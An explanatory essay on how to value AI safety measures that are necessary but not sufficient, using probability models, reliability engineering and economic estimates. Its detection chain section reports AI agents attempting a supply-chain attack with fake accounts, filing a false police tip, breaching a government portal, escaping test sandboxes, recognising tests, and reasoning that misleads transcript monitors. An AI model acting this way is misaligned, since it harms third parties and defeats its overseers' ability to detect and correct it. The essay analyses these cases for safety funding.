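# Investing in Necessary but Insufficient AI Safety Measures When Overall Success Is Unknown

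## Why a required safety measure may still not be enough

Most of the work that researchers, companies and governments fund to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm addresses only part of the problem. A test may show that a model behaves dangerously without making it any safer, and a law that requires companies to report accidents does not by itself prevent them. Yet a safe outcome may be impossible without some of these partial measures. Deciding whether to fund one is hard because it may achieve nothing unless several other things also go right, and often nobody can defensibly estimate the chance that they will.

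A condition is *necessary* for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it, and *sufficient* if the outcome always follows from it. Fuel is necessary for a journey in a petrol car but not sufficient, because the car also needs a working engine and a driver. In this section, a *required measure* is a safety measure that is necessary for a safe outcome but not sufficient, because other things must also go right. Those other things are the *remaining requirements*.

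### Requirements and backups

Safety measures can be requirements, which must all hold, or *backup measures*, any one of which can secure safety even if the main plan fails. Suppose a plan has five requirements, each of which holds with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. Now suppose a plan has five independent backups, each of which works with probability 0.5. The chance that all five fail is 1 in 32, so the chance that at least one works is about 0.97, even though each backup is much less reliable than each requirement.

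Both calculations depend heavily on the failures being independent. If one mistake can disable all five backups, the plan is little better than one with a single backup. The chance of meeting every requirement is higher than 0.59 if the requirements tend to be met together, for instance because the same careful company handles them all.

### Probability, expected value and the notation

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely something is. For events that happen only once, such as the arrival of a new and powerful technology, it expresses a degree of confidence, because there is no long run of cases to count. A *conditional probability* is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. The chance that both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. If a test has a 0.6 chance of revealing a dangerous behaviour,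 and a revealed behaviour has a 0.5 chance of being noticed, the chance of both is 0.3.

*Expected value* is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A 0.3 chance of gaining 100 units, and otherwise gaining nothing, has an expected value of 30 units. If getting that chance requires giving up 10 units, the net expected value is 20.

Six symbols represent the quantities that matter in deciding whether to pay for a required measure. The right-hand column applies them to an improved test for dangerous behaviour.

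| Symbol | Meaning | For an improved test |
|---|---|---|
| p | The chance that the measure works | The chance that the test reveals the behaviour |
| Δ | The increase in p that an investment buys | How much the improvement adds to that chance |
| q | The completion probability: the chance that all remaining requirements are met, given that the measure works | The chance that, once the test has revealed the behaviour, people notice, report and fix it |
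| V | The value of a safe outcome | The worth of avoiding the harm |
| c | The cost | Money, staff and computing time |
| h | The expected harm the investment causes if the remaining requirements fail | For example, harm from a release that the test encouraged |

The chance of a safe outcome is p times q, where p is the chance that a required measure, such as a test, works and q is the chance that everything else needed for safety works if the measure does. Spending more on the measure can't raise the chance of a safe outcome above q. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.3, the chance is 0.18, and a perfect test would raise it only to 0.3.

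The condition "given that the measure works" in the definition of q affects how q should be estimated. A company that has paid for good tests is probably more willing than the average company to act on bad results. If so, an average over all companies would underestimate q for those that have the tests.

### The chain from a dangerous behaviour to a remedy

Detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models is a good example because incidents in 2026 put almost every part of the process on public record. Developers and government institutes run a model through staged tasks, or *evaluations*, and keep a transcript of what it did. This work prevents harm only if the test reveals the behaviour, someone notices it, the people responsible hear of it, they are willing to act, and an effective remedy exists.

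In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the cybersecurity skills of Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. During the test, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to a real project that had no part in the test, and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it.

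In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how common such behaviour is by placing eight models in 100 simulated scenarios where a similar attack was possible but out of bounds. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 8% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The rates for two of Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, were 0.3% and zero.

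That problem may be on its way to being solved, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's newer models are better behaved or better at recognising a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs, while the newer models raised it far more often. Tests can also overstate the problem. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may be higher than it would be if the model believed its surroundings were real.

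This means that a clean result carries less information for the newer models than it did for Mythos 5, so p is lower than the test's designers would like. It doesn't show that the newer models are dangerous. Anthropic similarly acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise its tests more consistently than researchers believe, as Kumari reported in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

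On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that one of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the tip claimed that the sender had seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page, though the page described no suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

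According to the police account in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it. The test had recorded the behaviour on the first day, but no one noticed the record for ten weeks.

A safety review can find serious incidents and still miss others. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, and that same day it found enough signs of models reaching the open internet to stop all such evaluations. The review covered about 141,000 transcripts, and the earliest incidents in Anthropic's first account dated from April. Anthropic later explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the search had missed a set of transcripts, including one of an incident from January. Staff found them in August only because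 they were assembling material for METR, an outside evaluation group. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

Reading more transcripts will not catch every incident. In many of its attacks, Mythos 5 reasoned from bad evidence that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues pointed out that such reasoning can mislead an automated monitor. They added that Anthropic's monitor, which reads finished transcripts, would probably not have flagged a similar incident at the company, because the model's stated reasons made its actions look acceptable.

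**The people responsible hear of it.** Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on 7 October, nine days after finding the tip. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic found the tip.

Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the breach, and that the company took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. OpenAI attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts",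 according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

OpenAI reported the breach on 10 September by emailing an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't learn of the breach until nine days after it was sent. Reporting the breach looks like one step on paper but involved several, and part of the delay the government complained about arose within the government itself.

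**They are willing to act.** The record on willingness is better. Anthropic halted the automated test that had produced the police tip and later cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and the Australian government set up a task force. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that OpenAI had also paused some training of new models for two weeks and that Anthropic had done so for several. OpenAI's pause came after its models breached another AI company, Hugging Face.

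These pauses were real setbacks for firms in a race, but they were modest, and the firms chose them after the incidents had happened. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but ad hoc, and that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. A company's readiness to lose a few weeks is only weak evidence of what it would do if the remedy meant giving up a leading product.

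**A working remedy exists.** Without this link the other four achieve nothing, a point the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has made about warnings in general. One kind of remedy stops the harmful action. Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into acceptable and suspect. According to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks a suspect action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. When Anthropic tested its newer blocking tools for web access, they stopped every case the company reported in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. That is encouraging, though a tool should catch cases its builders already knew about.

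The other kind of remedy changes how the model behaves, and the evidence for it is weaker. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in simulation and edited the summary from which Mythos 5 resumed its work. With 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, the model still attacked in every run they observed. Adding a section headed with an instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 runs in 25, which is still far too many for an action nobody can undo.

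Better training may do more, but the newer models' awareness of tests makes it unclear whether it already has. The last link therefore depends on the first, because developers need a test they can trust to know that a remedy worked.

In both the Philadelphia and the Medicare cases, the news eventually reached the people responsible, and some action followed. Whether a slow step counts as a failed one depends on how fast the harm arrives. A delay of 72 days is tolerable for a form in a spam folder, but for an attack that spreads in an hour it is the same as never noticing. That is why OpenAI's new monitoring, as Nolan described it, aims to alert staff within 30 minutes and automatically pauses the activity if they cannot resolve the alert in that time.

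Harm in the two cases stayed small for reasons outside the chain. Spam screening caught the false tip, and the tip site never forwarded it to investigators. The Medicare portal held only aggregated data and no patient histories, as Jose and Thomas reported in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (2026). The spam screening was a backup in the strict sense, because it worked while nobody at Anthropic knew anything was wrong, but the absence of patient histories from the portal was closer to luck.

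### How to test a claim of necessity

People often call a measure necessary when they mean that it is important or would help. We can test whether it is necessary by looking for a plausible route to safety without it. If such a route exists, the measure is not necessary, however useful it may be. If a serious search finds none, the claim that it is necessary stands for now, though failing to find a route is weak evidence that none exists.

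Detection is less clearly necessary than one might expect, because containment can prevent some harms without it. Writing about its own incident, AISI (2026) held that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. A model with no connection to the outside world cannot attack a stranger's software, even if nobody has detected that it would try.

Containment is plausible for tests, but someone still has to check that it works. In the four cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, Claude's instructions led it to believe it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. Containment also doesn't help once customers want a model that can browse the web and send email. And some measures described as containment are actually detection, because a classifier that blocks escape attempts has to recognise them first.

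A developer could also achieve safety without detection by training a model that never attempts anything harmful, even if nobody ever tests it, so detection is not strictly necessary for safety. It is more defensible to say that without some way to detect dangerous behaviour, nobody can have good grounds for giving a powerful model free access to outside systems. Whether that is enough to call detection required depends on how likely one thinks an unexamined model is to be harmless. Calling it required slightly overstates its value if that chance is small, but is wrong if the chance is large.

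Whether a measure is required also depends on how broadly it is described. Some way of noticing what is in the transcripts may be required, but no particular scan is, and Anthropic's first scan turned out to be replaceable by a wider one. In the Medicare case, either OpenAI or the Australian government could have noticed the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the inquiry would also examine why the government's own systems had missed it. When several measures can do the same required job, a funder who pays for one of them is not funding something that is itself required.

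### Three questions for whoever pays

Suppose that a measure passes the test. Anyone deciding whether to fund it still has three questions to answer:

1. What is the measure worth, given what it adds to p, what it costs, and how likely the rest of the plan is to succeed?
2. Compared with what? The same money could strengthen a weaker link in the chain, or pay for a backup that needs none of the links.
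3. How should one decide when q is unknown?

The incidents of 2026 help less with the third question than their number suggests. Somebody eventually noticed every one of them, so any success rate calculated from them leaves out the cases in which the second link failed for good. Nearly all of them also did little damage, and the people involved had weeks to respond. An estimate of q based on them would be a poor guide to a model that hides what it is doing, or to harm that is complete before anyone reads the transcript.

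## What one required measure is worth

Since the chance of a safe outcome is p × q, an investment that raises p by Δ changes it to (p + Δ) × q. The gain is Δ × q, and multiplying it by V, the value of a safe outcome, gives the worth of the investment before subtracting its cost:

worth = Δ × q × V

Suppose better tests raise the chance of revealing a dangerous behaviour from 0.6 to 0.7, and the rest of the plan has a 0.3 chance of succeeding. The chance of a safe outcome then rises from 0.18 to 0.21, or three percentage points. A funder who counts the full ten-point improvement as added safety values the tests at more than three times their worth. But giving nothing because the plan will probably fail undervalues them, since three points can be worth a great deal when V is large.

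The starting value of p does not appear in the formula, so if q is the same, adding ten points to a poor test is worth as much as adding ten points to a good one. Improving the poor test may well cost less.

### Which completion probability to use

An investment can change the outcome only in cases where the measure would work with it but fail without it. The q in the formula must therefore be the chance that the remaining requirements hold in those cases. That chance can be far from the average over all cases in which the measure works.

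Suppose AI developers are ranked from most careful to least, and the top 80% already run tests that work, but only the top 60% would act on a bad result. A grant that brings working tests to the next 10% of developers achieves nothing, because none of them would act. The right q for that grant is therefore zero, even though three in four of the developers who already have working tests would act, which suggests a q of 0.75. If the figures were swapped, so that the top 60% had working tests and the top 80% would act, every developer the grant reached would act, and the right q would be 1.

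The same problem arises in milder forms among real developers. A company that tests only because a law requires it or someone else pays may be less willing to act on the results than one that chose to test. A new law or subsidy would add companies of the first kind to those that already test.

### Birnbaum importance

Reliability engineers have worked with this q for decades under another name. In 1969 the mathematician Zygmunt William Birnbaum proposed measuring the importance of a component by how fast the reliability of the whole system rises as the component becomes more reliable. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, gives three ways to calculate it:

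- take the derivative of the system's reliability with respect to the component's reliability;
- subtract the system's reliability when the component has failed from its reliability when the component works;
- find the probability that the component is critical, meaning that the other components are in a state where the system works if this one does and fails if it doesn't.

For a required measure that is independent of the rest of the plan, all three give q. The derivative of p × q with respect to p is q. The plan succeeds with probability q if the measure works and probability 0 if it fails, a difference of q. The measure is critical exactly when everything else holds, which has probability q.

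Rausand also defines an *improvement potential*, the amount a perfect component would add. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.3, it is 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12. Because perfect components are rarely available, engineers also calculate a credible improvement potential from the best component they could realistically install. For a required measure, that is Δ × q.

The three calculations agree only if the components fail independently. Miziuła and Navarro, in *Birnbaum importance measure for reliability systems with dependent components*, point out that independence is unrealistic for parts that share an environment, such as the engines of a plane, and that without it the calculations measure different things. They build on the derivative, and prove that it equals the chance that the whole system fails at a given moment if the component fails at that moment. In the ranking of developers, the derivative is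 zero, which is the right answer for a small grant, while comparing plans with working tests to plans without them gives 0.75. But the derivative assumes that the investment leaves the pattern of dependence between the parts unchanged, and a grant aimed at developers with good reporting procedures would change it.

### The O-ring model

The product formula also implies that the parts of a plan raise each other's value. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) builds a theory of wages and firms on this property. It is named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. In the model, making a good takes several tasks, and a worker's skill at a task is the average share of the good's full value that remains after the worker's part in it. Expected output is proportional to all the workers' skills multiplied together.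 A firm cannot make up for poor work at one task by assigning more people to it.

A firm whose other workers are all highly skilled therefore gains the most from a skilled worker in the last job. It outbids other firms for that worker, so people of similar skill end up working together. Small differences also compound, so raising the reliability of each of five tasks from 90% to 95% increases the chance that all five succeed from 59% to 77%. Kremer used this to explain how modest differences in skill could produce very large differences in income between countries.

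The same arithmetic applies to safety measures. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.3, raising p by 0.1 adds 0.03 to the chance of success, and raising q by 0.1 adds 0.06. Doing both adds 0.10, which is more than the 0.09 from adding the separate gains. A required measure is therefore worth more today to anyone who expects the rest of the plan to improve.

Kremer's skill score also covers partial damage. A skill of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or a product that always keeps 95% of its value. Similarly, q can stand for the expected share of V that survives, for instance when developers fix a dangerous behaviour after it has already done some harm. But Kremer assumed that workers make mistakes independently, and a careless developer is likely to make several mistakes at once.

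### The break-even completion probability

An investment is worth its cost if Δ × q × V is greater than c. Dividing both sides by Δ × V gives

q > c / (Δ × V)

The right-hand side is the *break-even completion probability*. It depends only on the cost, the improvement and the stakes, so a funder can calculate it before forming any view about the rest of the plan.

Suppose a government can pay $5 million for a test that adds 0.05 to the chance of revealing a dangerous behaviour, and that a safe outcome avoids $1 billion of harm. The break-even completion probability is 5 / (0.05 × 1,000), or 0.10.

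| Completion probability (q) | Worth of the test | Worth minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $1 million | −$4 million |
| 0.10 | $5 million | 0 |
| 0.30 | $15 million | $10 million |
| 0.60 | $30 million | $25 million |

The decision to fund the test depends only on whether q is above 0.10. Two advisers who put q at 0.2 and 0.7 disagree strongly about the future, but both should recommend paying. If they put it at 0.05 and 0.2, their disagreement affects the decision and is worth some effort to resolve. Knowing only that q is above 0.10 is not enough to rank the test against other uses of the money.

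Sometimes the government can decide without estimating q. If the test added only 0.004, the break-even figure would be 1.25. No probability can exceed 1, so the government should refuse however optimistic it is.

The break-even figure depends on the accuracy of the estimates behind it. If the test's makers have exaggerated Δ and it is really 0.01, the threshold for q rises from 0.10 to 0.50. A funder who doubts both numbers can estimate their product instead. At these stakes, the test is worth funding if Δ × q is above c / V, which is 0.005, so it must raise the probability of overall success by more than half a percentage point. The required increase is larger if the investment could do harm when the rest of the plan fails.

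### Measures that help but are not required

Few measures are strictly necessary. Suppose the plan succeeds with probability s₁ if the measure works and s₀ if it does not. The overall chance of success is p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀, and raising p by Δ adds Δ × (s₁ − s₀). The worth of the investment is therefore

worth = Δ × (s₁ − s₀) × V

For a required measure, s₀ is zero and s₁ is q, which brings back the earlier formula.

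Suppose a developer has a 0.30 chance of a safe outcome with working detection and 0.10 without it, because containment alone might be enough. The $5 million test is then worth $10 million. Treating detection as required would put the test's value at $15 million, which is 50% too high. If containment raised the chance without detection to 0.25, the test would be worth only $2.5 million, half its price.

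Rausand analyzes a small system that fits this case, in which component 1 must work and so must either component 2 or component 3. The importance of component 3 is p₁ × (1 − p₂), the probability that component 1 works and component 2 has failed. Here, component 1 is the developer's willingness to act, component 2 is containment, and component 3 is detection. If containment were 90% reliable, detection would matter only in the 10% of cases where containment failed, and only if the developer was then willing to act.

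*Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe*, a post on the LessWrong forum, combines both kinds of dependence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can. According to *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe*, avoiding disaster takes enough success on three pillars together:

- technical research that makes AGI safe and can tell whether it is;
- developers who decline to release an unsafe system;
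- coordination, so that rivalry does not push developers into releasing one anyway.

Each pillar needs at least a little progress, since even a cheap and complete technical solution does nothing until developers adopt it. Beyond that minimum, more progress on one pillar can partly make up for less on another. For example, the post sets victory at 100 points, which could be split almost evenly among the pillars or divided 90, 5 and 5.

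Suppose a plan needs 100 points in total, and an investment raises the technical pillar from 40 points to 50. The investment makes the difference only if the other two pillars together supply at least 50 points but fewer than 60. With fewer than 50 the plan fails anyway, and with 60 or more it would have succeeded without the investment. In the product formula, by contrast, better prospects elsewhere always make the measure more valuable. That formula fits better when the other pillars are near their minimum. When they are well above it, the point total fits better, because the measure may become unnecessary.

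The pillars also affect one another. A foolproof way to read an AGI's mind would be worth 60 points on the technical side, and it would make release decisions so much easier that another 60 points might follow with little extra effort. This is a reason to estimate q on the assumption that the measure works. The post also warns that three chances of 10% do not multiply to one in a thousand when the same conditions favour all three. The post relies on the strong assumption that releasing an AGI with the wrong goals would almost certainly kill everyone, and nobody can measure a pillar point. It is useful for thinking about how measures combine, but it cannot provide a number for q.

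### What averaging hides

Funders rarely know Δ exactly either. If Δ and q are correlated, multiplying their averages gives the wrong expected value for their product.

Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In the first, the measure adds 0.10 and the rest of the plan succeeds with probability 0.5. In the second, the measure adds 0.02 and the rest of the plan succeeds with probability 0.02. On average, the measure adds 0.06 and the rest of the plan succeeds with probability 0.26. The product of these averages is 0.0156.

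| | Gain in one world | Gain in the other | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measure helps most where the rest is likely to succeed | 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 | 0.0252 |
| The measure helps most where the rest is likely to fail | 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002 | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 | 0.006 |

The average gain is the average of Δ times the average of q, plus their covariance, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. Here the covariance is 0.0096 in the favourable case and −0.0096 in the unfavourable one.

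This can reverse a decision. If the measure costs 1% of V, the break-even completion probability at the average Δ is 0.01 / 0.06, or about 0.17. The average q of 0.26 is well above that, but in the unfavourable case the measure gains only 0.6% of V, less than its cost.

Weighting each world's q by Δ, the amount the measure helps there, corrects this. The weighted average is 0.42 in the favourable case, which is above 0.17, and 0.10 in the unfavourable case, which is below it. This is the same rule as before, because weighting by Δ counts each world by how often the investment makes the difference in it.

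Either pattern is plausible. A test reveals more about a model that doesn't recognise it as a test, and such a model may also be easier to correct, in which case Δ and q would rise together. But if Kremer's matching applies, the developers best able to use good tests will probably have bought them already, so a subsidy would add most where q is low.

### Jones's estimate for the United States

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) put real figures into a calculation of this kind. Jones asked what share of national income the United States should spend to lower the chance that AI kills everyone.

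American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they judge safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which is about $85,000. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, spending 5% to 10% of income a year to reduce it could be appropriate, depending on how well the spending works. Jones compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The calculation does not count benefits to future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending to reduce the risk of catastrophes, without relying on the distant future.

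In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of a period, ten years in the baseline, humanity either dies out or survives. The person should keep spending until the last dollar of lost consumption hurts as much as the reduction in risk is worth. The risk left after spending x is

δ(x) = δ₀ × (1 − φ) + δ₀ × φ × e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, and φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove. The baseline sets δ₀ at 1% and φ at one half. The effectiveness of spending, α, depends on ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate, which is also set at one half. Together, these assumptions mean that spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones put it in slides from August 2025.

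The best level of spending in the baseline is 15.8% of GDP a year. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Risk with no spending is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8 |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
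| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 |

More effective spending can lower the best budget, because the money does its work sooner.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 1, and ξ from 0 to 0.99. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, or more than $310 billion a year according to Gilson (2026). In 33% of the runs, the best budget was zero because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective.

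### Where the unknown q enters Jones's model

Rearranging the risk formula shows how it relates to the product formula:

δ(x) = δ₀ × [1 − φ × (1 − e^(−αx))]

The term 1 − e^(−αx) starts at zero and approaches 1 as spending grows, so it can represent p, the chance that the funded work succeeds. The share φ can represent q, because it limits how much of the danger even perfect work would remove. On this reading, Jones assumes a completion probability q of one half in the baseline and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely in the simulations, with no measurement to support either choice.

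With the other baseline values, spending is worthwhile in the model only if φ is at least about 0.12. Even a pessimist might accept a completion probability that high, but the threshold is probably too low because the model seems to undercount the cost. In the baseline, Jones values removing all the removable risk at 0.6 of a year's GDP, yet spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years comes to about 1.6 years of GDP. That is more than the whole benefit is worth, and the spending would remove only part of the risk. The mismatch probably arises because the model compares a benefit measured in years of consumption with one year of spending, when the spending lasts ten.

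A rough calculation using the figures in the August slides supports the same conclusion. Reducing the risk from 1% to 0.75% is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life, while spending a year's GDP costs about $86,000 per person. Smaller sums return more per dollar, but even the first dollar returns only about 40 cents on the assumed curve.

Counting all ten years of spending raises the break-even φ from 0.12 to about 1.2, so at a 1% risk no completion probability would justify spending anything. At a 5% risk, the lower of two median estimates that Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers, the break-even φ is about 0.24. Large budgets can therefore still be justified after this correction, but only with a higher risk than the baseline, some concern for future people, or spending that works better than the curve implies.

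Spending may well work better, at least at first. Jones also made a rougher calculation that doesn't use the curve. It assumes that spending 1% more lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level, and it gives a budget of 1.8% of GDP. Spread over ten years, that is 0.18% of GDP, or more than $50 billion, a year. The earlier assumption about effectiveness supports no spending at the same 1% risk.

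In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025), Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put question marks beside that 0.01. Lashkari praised the paper for taking on an important problem despite the lack of data, but doubted the comparison with Covid-19 because the pandemic's deaths were plain to see and the cost of limiting them was well defined, while it is less clear what an investment against extinction by AI would consist of. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Jones's paper, had read only a summary but similarly complained that it left out how much risk reduction a dollar buys.

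Lashkari also questioned whether society can choose its safety spending separately from its pace of AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development, so their cost includes lost or delayed benefits. This would make c larger than the safety budget and raise the break-even completion probability. Lashkari was also wary of the surveys behind the 1% figure, because respondents may misjudge small probabilities and can be swayed by how questions are worded. The model assumes a single fixed probability of disaster, so it doesn't account for people's dislike of unknown odds. It also includes only one decision, which leaves out what people might learn over time.

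The value of a safe outcome is also open to dispute. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, examined US spending to guard against asteroids, another danger that could kill everyone. By a rough estimate, about $3 billion of spending lowered the chance of an impact that would wipe out the American population by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. With 340 million people, that is about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's model uses for someone with 30 years left to live.

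Chevalier does not conclude that lives are worth so little. Voters may find small probabilities hard to judge, and each country may leave others to pay. But if V were a tenth as large, every break-even completion probability would be ten times as high. Asteroid defence also uses much better-defined technology. In 2022 NASA deflected a harmless asteroid, showing that the method can work. AI safety has had no comparable demonstration, so there is less reason to assume a completion probability as high as one half.

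## Choosing between a required measure and its alternatives

A required measure can be worth more than it costs and still be the wrong purchase, because the same money might do more good elsewhere. If the alternative is another requirement of the same plan, a funder can compare the two without knowing the chance that the whole plan succeeds. If the alternative is a backup, or something unrelated to the plan such as road safety, the funder has to estimate that chance.

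### Comparing two requirements of one plan

Suppose a plan has three independent requirements, which hold with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. All three hold with probability 0.04. A grant can raise any one requirement's probability by 0.05.

| Chance that the requirement holds | Chance that the other two hold | Gain in overall success | Proportional gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 6.25% |
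| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 50% |

Raising the probability of the weakest requirement by five points increases the chance of overall success eight times as much as raising the strongest by the same amount, because the other two requirements are eight times as likely to both hold.

Success may also depend on a fourth requirement, such as peace between the major powers, whose probability nobody can estimate. Every gain in the table would halve if that probability were 0.5 and shrink to a hundredth if it were 0.01. Either way, funding the weakest requirement remains the best choice by the same ratio, so the funder can rank the three grants without knowing the fourth probability.

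The algebra is short. If P is the chance that the whole plan succeeds, the completion probability for a requirement that holds with probability p is P / p. Raising p by Δ therefore adds Δ × P / p to the chance of success. P and the value of a safe outcome are the same for every requirement of the plan, so they cancel, and the funder should choose the requirement with the highest proportional improvement per unit of cost:

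(Δ / p) / c

Cost can change how the requirements rank. If a grant for the weakest requirement costs $10 million and grants for the other two cost $1 million each, the weakest ranks last, with a 5% improvement per million dollars, compared with 10% for the middle requirement and 6.25% for the strongest.

The rule also requires less information than it seems to, because only the ratio Δ / p matters. Two advisers may disagree about whether a treaty has a 1% or a 10% chance and still agree that a campaign would raise that chance by a fifth.

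As a requirement improves, each further point is worth proportionally less. Going from 0.10 to 0.15 is a 50% improvement, but going from 0.15 to 0.20 is only 33%. If a point costs the same for every requirement, the weakest requirement remains the best investment until it catches up with the next weakest.

The cancellation fails if the grants reach different developers and some are more likely than others to do everything else that safety requires. The funder then has to go back to comparing Δ × q for each grant.

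### When the weakest requirement is the wrong choice

A requirement may be weak because people have already tried to improve it and failed. In the example, a grant that adds 0.05 to the middle requirement raises the overall chance by 10%. The same money has to add at least 0.01 to the weakest requirement to match that. If it adds only 0.005, it does half as much good, even though the plan can't succeed without that requirement.

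The supposed weak link may also not be required. Suppose that when the third requirement fails, another route does the same job with probability 0.6, as containment might do for detection. The job then gets done with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.64, and the plan succeeds with probability 0.256. Raising the third requirement's probability by five points now adds only 0.008 to the plan's chance of success, because the other route would often have done the job anyway. The same increase adds 0.016 on the strongest requirement and 0.0256 on the middle one, so the grant for the third requirement goes from the best of the three to the worst.

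### Backups and unrelated uses of the money

A backup matters only when the main plan fails. If P is the main plan's chance of success and b is the chance that the backup works when the main plan fails, the total chance of safety is P + (1 − P) × b. In the three-part example, raising b from 0 to 0.05 adds 0.96 × 0.05, or 0.048. That is more than twice the gain from the best of the three grants, and more than the main plan's own chance of success.

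P does not cancel out of this comparison. The next table compares the backup with a required measure that raises the main plan's chance of success to 1.5 times its current level, as the grant for the weakest requirement did.

| Chance that the main plan succeeds | Gain from the required measure | Gain from the backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0495 |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.048 |
| 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.0455 |
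| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

As the main plan looks less likely to succeed, the backup becomes worth more and the required measure worth less. At equal cost, the backup is the better choice when P is below b / (Δ/p + b), which is about 0.09 with these figures. A funder therefore only needs to judge whether P is above or below that threshold.

The Alignment Research Center, a small research organisation, is working on something close to a backup. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe it as a theoretical plan for alignment in case today's methods fail completely. Developers would still have to adopt it, so it is a backup only for those methods and still depends on the other requirements of the overall safety plan.

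Suppose today's methods have a 0.5 probability of working, and developers have a 0.2 probability of adopting a method that works. Adding a backup method with a 0.05 probability of working raises the probability of overall success by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.005. Raising the probability that today's methods work from 0.5 to 0.55 adds 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01. Because the probability of adoption multiplies both gains, the choice between them depends on how likely today's methods are to fail.

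To compare a required measure with an unrelated use of the money, a funder needs estimates of both q and V. The $5 million test in the earlier example breaks even at a q of 0.10. If the government could instead spend the money on road safety and get $3 of benefit for each dollar, the test would have to be worth $15 million, which requires a q of 0.30. In general, the required completion probability is the break-even probability multiplied by the best alternative's benefit per dollar.

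### Layers of defence

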